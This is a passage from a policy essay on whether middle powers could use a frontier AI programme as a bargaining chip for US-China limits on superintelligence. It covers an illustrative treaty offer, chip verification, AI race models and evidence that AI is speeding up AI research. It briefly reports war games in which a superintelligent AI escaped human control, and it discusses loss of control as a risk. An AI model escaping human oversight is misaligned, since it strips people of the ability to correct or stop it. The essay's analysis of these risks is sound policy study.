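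Oladimeji, who works on AI safety in Nigeria, replied that national interest and global safety could not be separated. A policymaker who understands how AI can be misused or escape oversight can better protect citizens and contribute more to international negotiations. Oladimeji agreed that middle powers probably could not stop the race, but thought they could affect how well it ended.

Amadori has argued in another discussion that public opinion could change. He thinks most people do not know that AI companies are trying to build superintelligence and would object if they knew. Alfour is less hopeful and now finds it almost inconceivable that any one country will take the lead.

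Leicht's evidence that Washington resists foreign regulation is strong. His evidence of harm to the safety movement is weaker, since he wrote that the most damaging perception, that advocates were going around American voters, had not yet spread. He accepted that countries in the chip supply chain had "real leverage" over AI development, although he thought using it would be economically suicidal. He also conceded that middle powers might influence AI development again if they first became stronger by pursuing their own interests.

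## What an AI offer to stop would say, and who might accept it

No government has offered to halt a frontier AI programme in exchange for limits on others, so the offer below is an illustration. It follows the pattern of NATO's 1979 communiqué, takes its limits and checks from two published plans, and uses made-up dates that assume a launch in March 2027.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, sets out "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

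### An illustrative offer

1. Programme. The participating governments will build a shared laboratory and data centres, and will finish a frontier model by March 2029.
2. Limits. They invite the United States and China to join them in banning any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs above 10²² will need approval and monitoring. No party will use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
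3. Deadline. The participating governments will start no run above 10²⁴ operations before 30 June 2028. If the United States and China have both accepted the limits by then, the governments will cancel the frontier model. If either has refused, training will begin.
4. What the coalition gives up. The governments will cancel their undelivered chip orders, disband the teams that train models, and use the chips they already have only to run existing models.
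5. Checks. Each party will declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and keep it at a site that the other parties can inspect.
6. Breakdown. Each party will be able to disable any data centre that the others build after the agreement. If the United States or China breaks the limits, the coalition may resume training after three months' notice.

An operation is a single arithmetic step, and 10²⁴ is a trillion trillion. The 2029 date is based on Leicht's estimate that a frontier model would take about two years. Abecassis and colleagues think middle powers could probably pool enough compute for frontier models within a few years, but that keeping up with the frontier would take much more money.

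NATO said only that successful talks could reduce the number of missiles it needed. In this offer, the coalition promises to cancel the whole model, which is clearer but leaves the coalition less to bargain with later.

The deadline falls before the first large training run because a trained model is very hard to give up convincingly. NATO got no agreement while its missiles were only a plan, but it could deploy them and scrap them later. The coalition would have to make its deal at the planning stage, when NATO failed to get one.

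### How strict the limits would be

The thresholds, which come from Scher and colleagues, are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. The 16-chip rule makes the limit hard to evade, because sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years at full speed to carry out 10²⁴ operations.

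A fixed limit also gets weaker over time, because researchers have been finding ways to train an equally capable model with about a third as many operations each year. At that rate, after three years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 2.7 × 10²⁵ achieved at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a step they acknowledge is controversial.

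The coalition could ask for less, such as Plan A. AI companies would keep making progress, but governments would prevent them from using AI to dramatically speed up AI research. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year." The United States and China would set a ceiling on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

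Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, though not the models themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the United States would lose its lead in methods but keep its lead in compute. He thinks this is a real concession to China and could help persuade it to sign.

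American companies would find a slowdown of this kind easier to accept than a ban, but it fits poorly with an offer to stop. Plan A calls for several companies in several countries to catch up with the frontier, because of concern about what a single leader might do with its power. A middle-power laboratory could keep working within the common ceiling, so the coalition would be offering to close a project that the agreement could leave open.

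### The place of middle powers

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement controlled by an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. Other countries that joined would accept the same limits on training, and those that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. The council could later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development," which might include the Netherlands or South Korea as well as a coalition with its own frontier programme.

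Plan A also starts with a deal between the two superpowers. Kokotajlo expects them to consult other countries from the start, because much of the chip supply chain is elsewhere, and to bring most major countries into a "Consortium" within a year or two. He doesn't specify how much power each would have. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes a smaller role for other countries in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. They would be "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. He adds that even this isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI.

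Some middle powers would host the superpowers' new data centres. The AI Futures Project worries that an agreement might collapse after several years of building, leaving both sides with far more compute for a new race, so it wants each superpower to be able to destroy the other's new data centres without starting a war. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the arrangement, under which China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move in on the Chinese sites, and China would probably destroy its chips to keep them out of American hands. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia.

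Kokotajlo says another country could take Canada's place, and that hosts could demand money, a share of the compute and the ability to see what happens inside the buildings. A host would have some influence without training its own model, but it would risk two superpowers fighting over the buildings on its territory.

Middle powers would have more control under multi-sovereign deterrence, which extends a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). The three expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, and want to make this threat a stable deterrent. In the multi-sovereign version, an international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few remote sites, and a minority of its members, perhaps 30%, could vote to switch the chips off.

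France, Britain and the EU could push for this in several ways. They could start with a small coalition, perhaps only Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and invite other countries to join its shared laboratory. They could bargain jointly using their positions in the chip supply chain, and France and Britain could make their nuclear forces harder to destroy. They could also announce roughly what kind of AI development they would treat as a threat, and respond to it first with trade restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and as a last resort with missile strikes on data centres.

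The shared switch is the best part of this idea because it would give smaller states real power inside an agreement and help the superpowers trust each other. The threats of attack are no more credible than those in Amadori, Alfour and colleagues' plan to prevent superintelligence.

### Why stopping is harder to trust than scrapping missiles

Inspectors could verify the destruction of the INF missiles by watching it, but they couldn't verify the deletion of an AI model the same way. The coalition could delete its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in front of American and Chinese inspectors and still have a copy in a safe. That copy would matter a great deal because the expensive part of the work would already be done. The AI Futures Project opposes publishing the weights of frontier models partly because a secret project could use them to start automating its own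 research.

Destroying every chip would remove much of the danger, but hospitals, companies and government offices would want to keep running existing models on them. If the chips were kept, inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre was running existing models or training a new one. Scher and colleagues think this would at first require inspectors to have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant features in the chips might make some of this inspection unnecessary.

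Monthly inspections would not be enough. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at half its theoretical speed, would carry out 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours. The EU's planned gigafactories are at least that large. Rebuilding a scrapped missile force takes years, but the coalition could resume training in an afternoon if it kept its chips, data and staff.

Regardless, the staff would still know which methods had worked and which had failed, and no inspector can remove that knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide could contribute to restricted research, and propose using interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to check what they were doing. Governments could keep track of a group this small, though voters in a democracy might object to the surveillance of scientists who had broken no law.

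China would also worry that the coalition's researchers could take what they knew to an American project, because most of the likely members are American allies. Even if the coalition had really stopped, China might conclude that it had just merged its work with the American project.

### What the coalition could dismantle or open to inspection

The coalition's most convincing concession would be chips that had not yet arrived. A programme as large as Leicht's would probably still be waiting for most of its chips in mid-2028. Washington could see from Nvidia's records that the orders had been cancelled, and Beijing could see by satellite whether construction had stopped. The coalition could not hide chips it had never received. Cancelling would also save much of the programme's largest expense, which might make the trade easier to defend at home.

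The coalition would need a full declaration of the chips already in place and equipment to monitor them. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI progress is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and equipping each new data centre would add between 0.1% and 1% to its price. Alexander writes that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. He reports the project's estimate that a secret programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

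That remainder would worry the coalition more than it would worry the superpowers. In October 2025, 1.5% of American compute equalled about 16,000 H100s, a fifth of the other six G7 members' combined total.

The verification equipment is not ready, and Alexander expects it to take one or two years to develop. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the AI Futures Project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring that has not started or is behind schedule. He also rejects the claim that verification would remove the need for trust. The parties would still have to trust the initial chip counts, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and one another's promise not to use inspections for spying. He is right, but arms control has never required perfect checks. The INF Treaty's inspectors, for example, could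 not search every forest in the Soviet Union. Each side only needs to be confident that it would discover a dangerous amount of cheating in time to respond.

The coalition could also design its data centres to make copying difficult. In Plan A, the network connections of secure sites are so slow that sending a model's weights out would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. If the coalition built its sites like this from the start, it could train a model and later make a reasonable case that no copy had left. That might let it bargain with a finished system after the June 2028 deadline. But the superpowers would believe the coalition only if their inspectors had been there throughout, and it is hard to imagine the coalition admitting Chinese inspectors before China had agreed to anything.

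A shutdown switch would be simpler. The coalition's chips could stop working unless they received a regular code from both Washington and Beijing. This would strongly commit the coalition not to resume, but either superpower could then break the agreement and disable the coalition's chips at the same time. The illustrative offer therefore applies switches to every party's new data centres, but not to those built before the agreement. The coalition would keep its older sites as insurance, which would make the superpowers trust it less.

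### Reasons to accept

A third project could be a problem for the superpowers even if it never took the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the limits on anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A well-funded middle-power laboratory would be an obvious candidate. Two governments that wanted to limit each other would therefore have to deal with the coalition, and they might prefer to pay it to stop.

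They might also worry about where the coalition's model would end up. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht expects a government that sees AI as a decisive military resource to try to keep its frontier systems away from third countries. A new laboratory spread across seven or more countries would give spies and criminals more places to steal from. Washington showed in June 2026 that it would withdraw a model from its own customers over a security concern.

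The programme would also compete for scarce chips. This would annoy American AI companies, but Washington could solve the problem by refusing the export licences, without accepting limits on AI.

Political cover is a better reason to accept the offer. A president who already wanted to slow the AI companies down would face their lobbyists and the argument that someone else will build the technology instead. An offer that stopped a foreign programme and bound China would answer part of that argument. Chinese leaders could likewise present the limits as a response to a request from many countries rather than a concession to Washington. The coalition's offer would then help leaders reach an agreement they already wanted for other reasons.

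### Reasons to refuse

Both superpowers might ignore the programme. Alexander describes the countries that make AI chips, other than the United States and China, as "client states kept on very short leashes." He underestimates the Dutch and South Korean positions in the supply chain, but officials in Washington may well share his view, and their estimate of the coalition's chances is the one that counts.

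The timing also weakens the offer. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, three months before the illustrative programme would deliver its model. A superpower that expected a similar timeline would not give anything up to stop a competitor that would arrive after the race was over. One that expected slower progress would take the programme more seriously, but would also see less reason to limit AI.

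A superpower that did take the programme seriously might do better by wrecking it than by accepting limits. In the invented example from the opening section, a superpower values accepting limits at 70 if it trusts the coalition, and refusing at 64 if the programme has a 0.9 chance of success. Suppose it could reduce that chance to 0.3 by cutting off chips. Refusing would then be worth 100 − (40 × 0.3), or 88, minus whatever the superpower lost by interfering. Accepting would be better only if that loss exceeded 18. Leicht's "coercion shield" of threatened embargoes is meant to increase the loss. China could not cut off American chips, but it has capable hackers, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

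Scher and colleagues weaken their own warning about the next developer in the same way. They believe a coalition led by the United States and China could bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work until it was no longer a threat. If so, the two superpowers could agree on limits between themselves and impose them without offering the middle powers anything.

The hardest problem is still that the coalition can't make either superpower believe the other's promise. Even willing governments might struggle to prove their good faith. Kokotajlo points out that chip smuggling may have left Chinese officials unable to account for all the chips in their own country, and so unable to show Washington where they are. He thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side and don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously. He thinks both views may change, but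 that the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because it is ahead.

His team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. It has run about 100 war games in which players act as governments and companies. In many of them the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development, but often only after a superintelligent AI had escaped human control. The games suggest that frightening behaviour by an AI system would do more to produce an agreement than the prospect of another competitor, though the results of war games depend heavily on who designs and plays them.

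### What governments asked for in autumn 2026

US-China diplomacy in 2026 gives some idea of what the two superpowers would agree to without pressure from a third AI programme. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

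Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to deal with its security risks and keep it under human control. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology and that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip sales to China just before the talks, according to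 BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

Both leaders are therefore willing to talk about AI safety, which would have seemed unlikely a year or two earlier. But a channel for discussing accidents and a promise about military decisions require little sacrifice from either country. Neither leader has publicly offered to limit how capable his country's models become, which is what the coalition would be asking for.

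Middle powers have mostly asked for less than that. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. Humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

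Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations," according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But the four guardrails do not limit training, compute or automated research.

Other appeals that month were similar. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on 23 November for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China had not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety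 group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits.

A coalition that issued the illustrative offer would thus demand far more than its likely members have asked for so far. The offer would also change their position in the talks. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker between the larger powers, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Britain could hardly keep that role while threatening to build a rival system.

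CFG's *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* suggests leverage that fits the broker's role better. Europe would develop tools for tracking chips and keeping tamper-evident records of their use, and supply them as a trusted third party. Washington and Beijing would each have good reason to distrust monitoring devices made by the other, so if they ever decide to limit AI, they will need equipment that both can accept. But CFG also wants Europe to build a shared frontier laboratory, and having its own models to protect would make Europe a less neutral supplier.

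## How a middle-power programme could speed up the race

If the superpowers refuse the coalition's offer, the coalition must either finish its frontier model or admit it was bluffing. Finishing the model would add a competitor to a race that supporters of limits already consider too fast. The United States and China might respond by moving faster, taking fewer precautions, or both. The best-known formal model of the problem is about precautions.

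### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

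A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping its precautions, which seldom changes the winner when μ is 10.

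In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops lowering its safety when the expected gain, εse/μ, equals the expected loss, ε/n. At that point s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

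If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take risks and strong ones do not. A team with capability x chooses s = x/T, up to a maximum of 1, where T = en − e + 1. The risk is

1 − nμ/((n + 1)T) when μ is below T

Tⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) when μ is T or more

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the gap between the top two teams matters. A leader that is ahead by Δ can afford a safety level of Δ/e, because the runner-up then gains nothing by cutting its own precautions. The risk is

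1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ)

when μ is at least e. Below that, the last term drops out.

### From two teams to three

The table applies these formulas to two and then three teams, with enmity at its maximum of 1.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 67% | 67% → 75% | 67% → 75% |
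| 2 | 0% → 33% | 33% → 50% | 42% → 53% |
| 4 | 0% → 0% | 8% → 11% | 23% → 32% |
| 6 | 0% → 0% | 3.7% → 3.1% | 16% → 22% |

A third team usually raises the risk. It lowers the risk only when capability matters a great deal (μ above about 5.1, or about 2.7 if e is 0.5) and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and an extra competitor makes a weak winner less likely.

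These figures assume that the newcomer is on average as capable as the other two, which overstates the capability of a middle-power programme. If everyone knows that the programme ranks third, it has no effect in the model, because the gap between the top two stays the same. It increases the danger if it moves into second place and narrows the leader's margin. Nobody knows the real value of μ, so the percentages show only the direction of the effect and how much it depends on the assumptions.

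The model also has no stage at which a team can offer to withdraw, but a simple extension can add one. Suppose the risk is R₂ with two teams, R₃ if the coalition joins and its offer fails, and r if the offer succeeds. The programme then reduces risk on average only if the chance of success is greater than

(R₃ − R₂)/(R₃ − r)

With μ at 2 and each team knowing only its own capability, R₂ is 33% and R₃ is 50%. Even a deal that removed all the risk would need more than a one in three chance of success, and a deal that halved the original risk would need more than an even chance. With μ at 4, a deal that removed all the risk would need a chance of about 21%. If the superpowers might have agreed on limits anyway, the required chances are higher. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 5–20% for something like Plan A is below all of these thresholds, though that estimate didn't cover the effect of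 a bargaining chip.

To bargain, a coalition must also show what it can do, and Armstrong and his co-authors find that such information is usually dangerous. In their model, at μ = 4, the risk rises from 8% with two teams that each know only their own capability to 32% with three teams that know everyone's. The real increase would be smaller, because the coalition would reveal only its own capability and not that of the superpowers.

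The paper recommends encouraging teams to merge, but a shared programme between France, Japan and South Korea would mostly add a team to the race, because probably none of them could build a frontier model alone. The programme would follow the paper's advice if each country were going to build one anyway.

### A trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the United States and China have less reason to race than people assume. Governments would race for superintelligence only if they expected it to bring a decisive military advantage. But a race for technology that powerful could provoke a war, end in loss of control of the AI, or give a few people in the winning country enormous power over everyone else there. Each government should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, and would race only if it expected the other to.

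Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. If q is the chance that the other state holds back, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine. Verification could therefore be far from perfect and still make holding back the better choice.

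The paper covers only two countries, so it does not address a third that offers to stop. If a third country could do just as much harm by racing, each government would need to trust both of the others. If those two were equally likely to hold back and decided independently, the chance that each one holds back would have to be above one in three, instead of one in nine with only two countries.

A coalition's offer to stop if the others stop is a conditional commitment, which can in principle lead them to cooperate. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any commitment between states is strong enough when survival is at stake, and they rely on verification instead. On their reasoning, the offer would help mainly if it brought inspections that the United States and China would not otherwise accept.

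In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues make the outcome depend on how much governments fear losing control. Each of two states either pauses or races, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The cost of the catastrophe, C, is a multiple of the value of winning safely. If the other state pauses, a state does better to pause too when

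C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ))(1 − P) − 1

W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and two equal states, both states race if C is below about 1.6. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they are in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where each will pause only if the other does. If C is above about 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

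The results change if one state is well ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning, it will pause whatever the other state does once C passes about 1.4, but the state behind will join the pause only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other state tries to overtake it. A middle-power coalition would start behind, so the superpowers would have good reason to suspect that it might keep going after they had paused.

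Roussel and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work, but they expect more players to make a moratorium harder to sustain. Neither they nor Katzke and Futerman model an entrant that offers to stop. The most important variable in Roussel and colleagues' model is fear of losing control, which a rival programme does little to increase.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar case without equations in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They warn that a rival may win the race, that the race may cause a war, and that humanity may lose control of AI. Extra developers increase the risk of losing control through the "unilateralist's curse," in which the least cautious of several actors decides the outcome for everyone. For example, if each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the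 chance that at least one does is 19% with two developers and 27% with three.

They discuss rivalry between the United States and China, not a third party that bargains over its own entry into the race. But their argument implies that a coalition would add to the danger until its offer was accepted.

### Chips, staff and secrets

A new programme would also affect the leaders in practical ways that these models leave out.

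A middle-power programme would probably speed up the race most through its demand for chips. Leicht's programme would spend around $70 billion a year on chips and data centres, about a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest in 2026. At first this would probably slow the leaders down. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that there aren't 3 million suitable chips available to buy, and that the coalition might have to buy out other customers' contracts. Over several years, however, the coalition's orders would help pay for new chip factories that would supply everyone, including the leaders.

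The chips would also outlast the programme. If the coalition gave up without a deal, it would have data centres drawing up to 6 gigawatts and few uses for them. American AI companies would be the obvious tenants, so a failed programme could end up giving the race's leaders extra compute. While it lasted, the programme would draw electricity from the members' own grids and take little from data centres in the United States or China.

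Hiring would spread research secrets. The coalition would recruit from American labs, and its staff would work across several countries with uneven security. No one has published an estimate of the effect, but a rough calculation is possible. Scher and colleagues' figures imply that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. Gaining six months' worth of secret methods would therefore be like having about 1.7 times the compute. For China in October 2025, that would have been like adding some 170,000 H100s to its 231,000. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that Chinese developers knew none of the methods and could use all of them.

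Published or stolen models could also help rivals, as Katzke and Futerman warn might happen with an American project. A middle-power model would be less useful to steal until it was better than China's own models. If the coalition published its models, as in Leicht's example of a follower four months behind, American companies might rush their next advance or have less money to spend on it.

A third competitor would also give politicians and companies another argument for haste. Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, and that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China. A European rival would add little to this argument in Washington, where competition with China already makes it persuasive. It might matter more in Beijing, because Chinese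 leaders could see a programme run by US allies as a second American one.

The offer's deadline could speed up the race, because a government that expects limits to start on 30 June 2028 has a reason to finish its largest training runs before then. A superpower that doesn't intend to accept the offer would still have this reason if it worried that an agreement was possible.

Finally, the programme would create thousands of well-paid jobs and a company, giving the workers and the company a reason to keep it going. Groups with similar interests have kept some American weapons in service. If the workers and the company lobbied successfully to continue the programme, the superpowers would face a developer outside any limits they had agreed.

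### The case that it would make little difference

The United States and China are already competing with each other, and so are American companies. A middle-power laboratory a year behind them would give them little reason to change their plans. It might even slow them slightly by taking some chips and researchers they would otherwise have had.

A middle-power laboratory could also do useful work on safety. Rendall and colleagues think that joint research on AI safety might succeed even if attempts to restrict development fail, and would make the first country to build superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. A publicly funded laboratory could publish such research without worrying about sales. It could also set an example by adopting strict standards for testing and security, though a laboratory trying to catch up would be tempted to relax them.

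The programme's sponsors could also promote limits. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models become. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published his company's data and welcomed work on shared measures.

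The proposed limits would rest partly on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Governments with their own laboratory would have experts who could judge such measures, and could press for binding versions. But the two companies started this discussion without pressure from a middle-power programme, and governments can hire experts without building a frontier model.

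The claim that the programme would do no harm is most convincing if the programme is too weak to influence the leaders' plans, but then they would not make concessions to stop it. A stronger programme would be a better bargaining chip and would also give the leaders more reason to hurry. The coalition could reduce this problem by slowing its own work during talks, at the risk of falling so far behind that its threat lost value.

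### How fast the leaders are moving

The best recent evidence on the leaders' pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

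According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR puts the speed-up at about two times but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, an index of test scores, has been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year.

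Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers." The removal makes the findings harder to check. It also suggests that the company thinks its methods would be valuable to competitors, which supports the worry about hiring.

If AI is doubling the overall rate of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress depends on both compute and better methods, and compute is growing at about its old rate, so discoveries have to come roughly two to three times as fast. Discoveries also depend on compute, for experiments, as well as on researchers' work. If the two matter equally, that work has to go four to nine times as fast. Cotra suggests a figure of about ten today, because the easiest discoveries run out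 sooner. She finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each improvement in AI keeps speeding up the next, which no public data can yet confirm.

Data from OpenAI suggest the same. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 of the company's models, all tested on the same collection of its own code. The models' loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

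Some critics doubt that AI caused either change. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. Coding agents were not good enough then to explain the change. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 may be a later instance of the same one-off gain. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's sudden improvement came from applying two years of ordinary research all at once.

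Both explanations are plausible. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably contributed to the change in late 2025. It also noted on 5 December that two broader measures of capability show no break in trend to match OpenAI's loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump, but that its unreleased models show continuing acceleration. The leaders are certainly not slowing down, and the evidence that AI is speeding up research is fairly strong for Anthropic and weaker for the industry as a whole.

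### Less time to trade

A coalition can trade an unfinished programme only after the superpowers start to take it seriously and before they stop caring about it. Faster AI progress would make them stop caring sooner. It would do much less to make them take the programme seriously sooner, because the programme still has to wait for planning permission and power lines, which AI does not speed up the way it speeds up research.

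In the illustrative offer, work starts in March 2027 and ends in March 2029. Suppose Washington and Beijing take the programme seriously once it is a year from completion, in March 2028, and lose interest once their own AI can do nearly all AI research. Kokotajlo's median estimate for that level of automation is the end of 2028, which would give the coalition about nine months to reach a deal. But Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's models lead its research by mid-2027 and come close to automating it by the end of that year. On that schedule, Washington and Beijing would lose interest before the programme had become a credible threat.

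The coalition's target would also rise. In two years, leaders moving at twice their former pace would make as much progress as they used to make in four. Even at METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, they would make nearly three years' worth. The coalition would therefore need more compute or better methods than it had planned for, and its parliaments would have to approve more money during the negotiations.

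AI could also speed up the coalition's own researchers, but the leading companies keep their best systems for internal use before releasing them. The coalition would work with older tools, and only for as long as the US government allowed their export.

Diplomacy is slow compared with AI development. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on European missiles in 1981 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987. The missiles were still worth trading after six years, but a frontier model would be out of date long before such talks ended.
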